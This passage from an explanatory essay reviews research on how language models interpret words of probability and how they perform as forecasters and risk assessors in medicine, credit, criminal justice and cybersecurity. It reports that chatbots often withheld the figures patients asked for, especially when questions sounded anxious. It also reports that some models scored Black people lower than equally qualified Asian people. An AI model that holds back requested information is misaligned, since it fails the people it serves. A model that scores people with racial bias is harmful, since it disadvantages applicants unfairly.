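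Most people take these words to mean much larger risks than the official ranges. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) compared those ranges with averages from an earlier review of human studies and with the interpretations of four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Term | People's average | European Commission | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
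|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Possible | 43.3% | none | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 60.1% | 10% or more | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |
| Likely | 71.9% | none | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |
| Usual | 75.4% | none | 42.0% | 15.1%, 52.5% |

Officially, a "rare" side effect affects at most 10 in 10,000 patients. People's average estimate for the word is 1,000 in 10,000, and chatbots' is 420. People also disagree with one another. The 95% interval for their average estimate of "very common" runs from 42% to 78%, and individual estimates must vary more widely, because the interval reflects only uncertainty in the average.

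Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots are closer to ordinary readers than to the official definitions, and warn that they may reinforce patients' misunderstandings. The comparison holds for most of the table, but Claude's 16.5% for "common" is much nearer to the official limit of 10% than to people's 58.7%. For "rare", the chatbots' 4.2% is slightly closer in percentage points to the official range than to people's average. Ratios are a better guide for small risks, though, and by ratio the chatbots are closer to people, since 4.2% is 42 times the official upper limit but a little under half of people's average.

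Whether a chatbot should use the official meaning of "rare" depends on where the patient read or heard the word. European leaflets use a defined meaning, and an estimate of 4% is clearly wrong there. If a friend said that a side effect was rare, the everyday meaning makes more sense. A chatbot would need to know where the word came from, or ask.

The chatbots also often avoided giving a figure. When Jackson and colleagues first sent them ordinary patient questions, without telling them to answer with a number, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no figure in about 93% of replies, Grok in 76% and Claude in 31%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of a reply without a figure by 4.6, and a more serious condition multiplied them by 3.3. Patients generally prefer a number, so the most worried ones were the least likely to get what they wanted. The figures in the table come from a second experiment, in which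 the researchers told the chatbots to give a single probability.

### GPT-4 and words of probability

Outside medicine, studies comparing GPT-4 with people on a wider range of probability terms seem to conflict. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's interpretations differed significantly from those of 123 people on 12 of 17 terms. The typical gap was 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". GPT-4 and people agreed on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The older GPT-3.5 was slightly closer to people than GPT-4.

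Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, asked GPT-4 and 50 people from a university's volunteer pool to put percentages on 23 probabilistic phrases. Half of the volunteers imagined a doctor describing the chance of a headache as a side effect, and half imagined a financial adviser describing the chance that investments would rise. GPT-4's answers were closer to the volunteers' answers than the median volunteer's were to those of the other volunteers.

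Both results can be true because they use different standards of comparison. If people's readings of "probable" run from 50% to 90%, a model that always answers 10 points from the middle of that range differs reliably from the group, but is closer to most members than they are to one another. Maloney and colleagues also found a consistent difference in their own data, where the volunteers' answers covered about 0.8 times as much of the scale as GPT-4's.

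Describing figures in words is harder for a model than reading them. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked it to describe the chance that the next one would fall below a given value. In one example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, so the chance is about 60%, and GPT-4 had to choose between "is likely to be", "is maybe" and three other phrases. It did better than random guessing but was often inconsistent, and step-by-step reasoning clearly improved its results on only one of four measures.

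In the study by Maloney and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its oddest answers for "low risk" and "not certain". It interpreted "not certain" as 50% for investments and 95% for headaches. The 95% did not recur in four further runs, so it was probably a fluke, but a patient could still receive such an answer.

GPT-4 read "low risk" as 10% for a headache and 85% for investments. The researchers left this pair out of their main analysis as an outlier, but GPT-4's explanation makes sense. The question about investments asked for the probability that they would rise in value. A low risk of losing money means a high chance of a gain, so 85% is a reasonable reading, even though the median volunteer gave a very different figure. "Risk" refers to the bad outcome even when the question asks about the good one. A patient who hears that an operation is low risk can't tell whether the surgeon means death, infection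 or a second operation, and has to ask which outcome the surgeon means and how many patients in 1,000 it happens to.

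## Whether forecasting skill carries over to risk assessment

The case for using language models to assess risk depends on four claims. First, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people on questions researchers can score. Second, the risks governments, insurers and hospitals care about are similar enough to those questions for the skill to carry over. Third, someone will notice and correct a model's mistakes. Fourth, an accurate probability is enough to decide what to do.

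There is good evidence for the first step, although it applies more to specialised systems and combined forecasts than to a chatbot that answers a question once. The other steps need separate evidence, because a system could forecast as well as the Metaculus Pros and still misjudge a risk that no tournament has covered.

### Rare events

Good Judgment says that, unlike ForecastBench's questions, its clients' questions concern emerging risks, new geopolitical situations and problems with little data. The company has a commercial interest in this distinction, but simple arithmetic supports it for rare events.

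If a factory fire would cost $10 million and has a true chance of 0.1% in any year, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. An assessor who puts the chance at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $100,000, but that mistake adds only 0.000081 to the assessor's Brier score on average. Cassi AI's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions is almost 60 times as large, and even that lead is too small to be statistically reliable, so a system could overstate every risk this rare tenfold and keep its place on the leaderboard.

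Forecasters can usually score well by ignoring rare risks. If 100 factories each have a 0.1% chance of a fire in a given year, there is a 90% chance that none has one. In that case, a forecaster who said a fire was impossible gets the best score, and one who correctly said 0.1% scores slightly worse. The first forecaster's error would show up in the scores only if there were a fire.

Metaculus' head-to-head score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities because it uses logarithms. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 0.1% loses about 0.7 points on average, and a forecast of 0.1% when the true probability is 1% loses about 1.4. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 50% loses about 2. The Brier score gives the first two errors the same tiny penalty, even though understating a danger is usually worse. But under any scoring rule, testing a 0.1%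 forecast takes thousands of similar cases, and many of the worst risks don't have them.

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare event by breaking it into more common ones. If a fire starts in 2% of years and the sprinklers fail in 5% of fires, the chance of an uncontrolled fire in a given year is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Small fires and sprinkler tests are common enough to check both figures. But the 5% has to be the failure rate during fires. If power cuts both start fires and disable pumps, the failure rate in routine tests will be too low.

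### Distant events

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by Astral Codex Ten, describes a test in which two commercial forecasting systems estimated the probability that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% after spending five minutes and $8 of credits and using 212 sources. Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

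The agreement is reassuring about consistency, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because forecasters who read the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody can check the answer until 2040, and perhaps not even then. FutureSearch notes in its explanation that the United States doesn't routinely track colds across the population and that the pandemic distorted the baseline for measuring any fall.

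Matching superforecasters is also weaker evidence of skill on long-term questions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term ones.

AI is the clearest example of a subject on which the best forecasters have been wrong in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have made the same error as human ones. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance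 of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

When a single event forecast at 5% happens, that is weak evidence of a forecasting error, since such events should happen one time in twenty. The repeated misses in one direction are stronger evidence, although some experts don't accept that there is a problem. A system that matches the superforecasters may only reproduce their error when it is used to assess AI risk.

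### What happens if

Risk assessment is mostly about choices, so it tends to require forecasts of what will happen under each option. For example, a health ministry may want to know how many people will die if it makes a vaccine compulsory and how many if it doesn't. Alexander's November agenda lists this kind of conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still have to test. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what conditional questions meant.

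The experts Alexander spoke to thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a clearer answer in a few months. The forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Suppose half of a country's 2,000 chemical plants are badly run. In a year without an inspection, a badly run plant has a 10% chance of an accident and a well-run plant has a 1% chance. An inspection halves the risk at both kinds of plant. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so they visit 800 of the badly run plants and 200 of the well-run ones.

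The 1,000 inspected plants will have about 40 + 1 = 41 accidents, and the 1,000 uninspected ones about 20 + 8 = 28. An accurate forecaster would therefore give an inspected plant a 4.1% chance of an accident and an uninspected one a 2.8% chance. A minister who took this difference to be the effect of inspection would abolish inspections, even though they halve the risk of an accident.

The remedy is to make separate forecasts for badly run and well-run plants, and for any other factor that affects both inspections and accidents. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, according to Alexander, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. If the list of factors is incomplete, the same error returns.

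Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, which shows them the range of outcomes with and without the change. The method could also produce enough rare disasters to score forecasts of them. Any conclusion about real-world forecasting would also depend on how far success in the game carries over.

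Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to build "conditional trees", sets of questions about nearer events whose answers should change a forecast of a distant danger from AI. Scoring these questions gives forecasters some feedback within a useful time, but linking the answers to the distant event still requires judgement.

### Scoring individuals

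Lenders, courts and employers assess thousands of people, and many of the outcomes are known within a few years. Researchers can therefore check a model's estimates directly, mostly without the difficulty that rare and distant events pose.

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 models on US census data. In the main task, a model read ten facts about a person, such as age, sex and place of birth, and estimated the chance that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The task has the same form as predicting a loan default, although income isn't a risk. The answer is uncertain because people with the same ten characteristics earn different amounts.

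The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned internally to the two possible answers with the probability it stated when asked for a number. They also trained two conventional programs, logistic regression and XGBoost, on 1.5 million census records. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between probabilities and actual frequencies. The last column shows how often a high earner got a higher probability than a low earner.

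| Forecaster | Calibration error, internal | Calibration error, stated | Brier score, internal | Brier score, stated | Correct ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat version | 21 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 84% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 27 | 25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 84% |
| Logistic regression | 3 | n/a | 0.18 | n/a | 79% |
| XGBoost | 0 | n/a | 0.13 | n/a | 90% |

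About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so giving everyone a 37% chance would have scored about 0.23. GPT-4o mini's internal probabilities ranked people well but scored slightly worse than that, because most of the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Asking for a number cut GPT-4o mini's calibration error from 24 points to 5 but made little difference for Llama.

The stated probabilities of GPT-4o mini and Mixtral beat logistic regression without any training on the census records, but XGBoost beat them all. A bank with years of loan records would therefore do better to train a conventional model such as XGBoost on them. A language model has the advantage of producing estimates where no such records exist, but without records nobody can tell whether it is as well calibrated as GPT-4o mini or as badly calibrated as Llama. Cruz and colleagues conclude that checking this will probably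 always require some local data.

An overall check can also miss errors that affect one group. Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest gaps, scoring Black people on average 17 and 13 points lower than Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. A lender who approved everyone above a fixed score would turn down more Black applicants who could have repaid.

### Reoffending and credit

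*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo with lay people and with COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. The comparison used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In an earlier study, 20 online workers had judged whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and the majority vote counted as the human prediction. The models answered the same question.

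The models were no more accurate than the lay people, and on average came within 2 percentage points of COMPAS. All three models predicted reoffending more often than it happened (47.6% of the defendants were arrested again), while the lay people and COMPAS came close to the true rate. Yes-bias could explain part of the excess, since the question named only the bad outcome. Mallari and colleagues didn't test the opposite wording.

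Attempts to improve the predictions had odd effects. Giving the models the COMPAS score or the human verdict made them more accurate, in some cases more accurate than people. Adding a photograph also helped, apparently regardless of what it showed. Telling a model to ignore race and other protected characteristics sometimes sharply reduced the number of people it expected to reoffend. Mentioning the defendant's race in the prompt could also raise or lower accuracy, with no clear pattern.

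Experiments that give people immediate feedback may overstate how well judges predict reoffending. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that participants who learned straight away whether each prediction was right did considerably better than those who didn't. Judges don't get that feedback. The review also reports that people sometimes match conventional algorithms at predicting reoffending and sometimes do worse, and that in one study of cash bail an algorithm's recommendations produced more errors than the judges did. All these comparisons count a new arrest as reoffending, and arrests also depend on where the police look.

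Research on credit gives less direct evidence. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, had ChatGPT rewrite loan officers' written assessments of borrowers. In most cases, statistical models predicted defaults better when they combined the usual financial data with the rewritten texts rather than the originals. This shows that ChatGPT can make written evidence more useful to another program, but not that it judges borrowers better than loan officers do. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of 60 studies, calls for standard tests and more work on fairness and invented facts.

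### Models in place of risk experts

Some risks have no outcomes to learn from and no crowd to consult, so organisations ask experts. The standard procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise. A three-round study usually takes three to four months. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear power plants took several hundred experts several years.

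Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI would increase the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, and tried using a model in place of human experts. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached assessed one kind, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed all nine kinds of attack, answering in the roles of five invented experts.

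On the shared scenario, the model's probabilities (for example, of an attacker getting past a particular defence) were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were up to 70% lower than the human estimates. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

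The errors grow because the method multiplies its parts:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

If the probability is right and each of the three quantities is 55% lower than the experts' figure, the total is 0.45³, or about 9%, of theirs. Numeracy tests concentrate on probabilities, which can't go above 100%, but quantities have no such limit and disagreement about them can be much larger. The nine human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities.

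Nobody knows whether the experts or the model came closer to the truth, and both produced strange answers. One expert's figure was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI. The model sometimes estimated less extra risk from a more capable AI, although the prompt described that AI as able to do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

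Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 on quantities with known values. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. On three sets of tasks, the panels' average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when using the average of the other agents as the estimate. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the estimates became little better than noise, so the panels relied heavily on knowing which AI models are strong. That knowledge may not help much with a question such as how many criminals will attack hospitals.

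They then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, two panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in making malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly reports a close match between a model and one of two groups of experts. When experts disagree that much, a model can match some of them without being right.

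In the other two studies, the models' estimates were close to the experts' near known starting values and diverged further from those values. On Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases in the number of attacks than the experts, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had estimated smaller ones in the original study. Under high warming, both models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

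Five invented experts are also much less varied than five real ones. In the first round, two personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 4.8 points for the same persona on different models. After the panel had seen a summary of its answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. The ranges that panellists called plausible contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by how far different models disagree and by the spread of answers before any discussion.

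Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, had five models and 50 professionals rate the risk in 18 descriptions of a company's security from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' 3.60, and the models' average was lower for every description. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.81, so the models agreed with the professionals much more closely on the order of the risks than on their size.

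Pinto and colleagues say that the models underestimated the risk, but there was no true figure to compare the ratings with, and a 4 out of 10 can mean different things to different raters. The descriptions were the company's own answers and were mostly positive. The professionals may have discounted them from experience, as a good auditor would, while the models took them at face value.

Specialists in AI risk disagree about using simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such methods, notes objections from some participants that the approach was new and lacked evidence, but also strong interest in testing it because human experts are scarce and expensive. The report recommends putting simulated experts through the same structured process as real ones.

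### Catching a model's mistakes

Researchers found some of these errors because they had human answers to compare with. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz's panels gave much lower figures than the experts for the ransom paid after an attack. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Most of the panellists had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, but the question was about the victims who pay. The researchers found the mistake by reading the panellists' written reasoning, and most of the gap closed when they reworded the question.

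Ordinary users check answers less thoroughly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which on its own answered 75% of them correctly. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

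Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. If that pattern holds for forecasting, human checking will improve accuracy less as the systems get better. But a person who can't improve the average forecast may still catch a rare and disastrous error that has little effect on average accuracy.

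In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One group's assistant followed the advice given to superforecasters, while another's was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than people with a weaker assistant that gave no forecasts. Even the overconfident assistant helped, perhaps because it made people think about the question or gave them facts they lacked. The study did not find consistent evidence that less skilled forecasters gained more.

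Numeracy should make some mistakes easier to catch. A numerate reader can see that a model has given "fire and sprinkler failure" a higher probability than "fire", or notice that an estimate leaves out the base rate. But they would need to know about criminals to notice that an estimate of the number of attackers is 70% too low. Numerate people also don't always apply their skill to conclusions that suit them. Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether numerate users catch more of a model's errors, and the answer probably depends on which errors the model makes.

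### From a probability to a decision

Suppose the factory owner can prevent the $10 million fire for $50,000 a year. Prevention breaks even when the annual chance of a fire is 0.5%. At the true chance of 0.1% it costs five times what it is expected to save, but at the mistaken 1% it appears to save twice what it costs. If prevention cost $2 million a year, it would not be worthwhile at either probability, so the mistake would not change the decision. The accuracy a probability needs therefore depends on the decision. The owner also needs a causal forecast of how much the measure reduces the danger, and needs to know whether the company could survive the loss.

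If people ask a model for a decision instead of a probability, its own attitude to risk affects the answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and other models of its time a standard questionnaire about risky activities, from extreme sports to financial gambles. Respondents rate how risky each activity is and how likely they would be to do it. The models rated the risks much higher than people do, especially risks to health and morality, but often weren't correspondingly more reluctant to take them.

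This mismatch is between two sets of written answers, and the models took no actual risks. The human figures came from earlier publications, and it's unclear what a model's stated chance of taking up an extreme sport means. Still, the result suggests that a model that describes a danger in alarming terms may not recommend a cautious choice.

Models also differ in their attitudes to risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that Claude took more risks, GPT and Gemini were more cautious, and all of them distorted probabilities when choosing between options. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with people on the same tasks and found that the models cluster in a narrow part of the human range. Someone who is unusually cautious, or who can easily afford to lose, would therefore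 get advice suited to a different person. People can keep the model's preferences out of the decision by asking for the probabilities and the size of each loss and weighing them themselves.

### When the case for models is strongest

The best argument for using models to assess risk is that without them there is often no estimate at all. Few small companies can pay for a panel of experts, and few panels meet again when the facts change. Lorenz and Fritz reran the sea-level study with observations published after the original, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A model can also answer the same question under twenty different assumptions in an afternoon, so people can see which assumptions affect the estimate. A rough figure with written reasons is also easier to dispute than a word like "unlikely".

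The case for using language models to assess risk is strongest where outcomes arrive often and quickly. An insurer could ask a model about claims from last year that the model hasn't seen, then compare its probabilities with what happened and correct them, checking each group of customers separately. If the insurer has many such records, it should also test whether a conventional program does better. Where there are too few outcomes to check, the safest use is to have the model estimate the probability of each step, let ordinary software multiply the probabilities, and ask human experts about the quantities.

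Forecasts published before the outcomes are known can be checked later. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compared forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of its own experts and of Metaculus. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes the systems' reasoning and keeps resolved and cancelled questions on the page, so failures can't be quietly removed. It also shows the experts' forecasts corrected for their pessimism. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July, with up to six more weeks of news.
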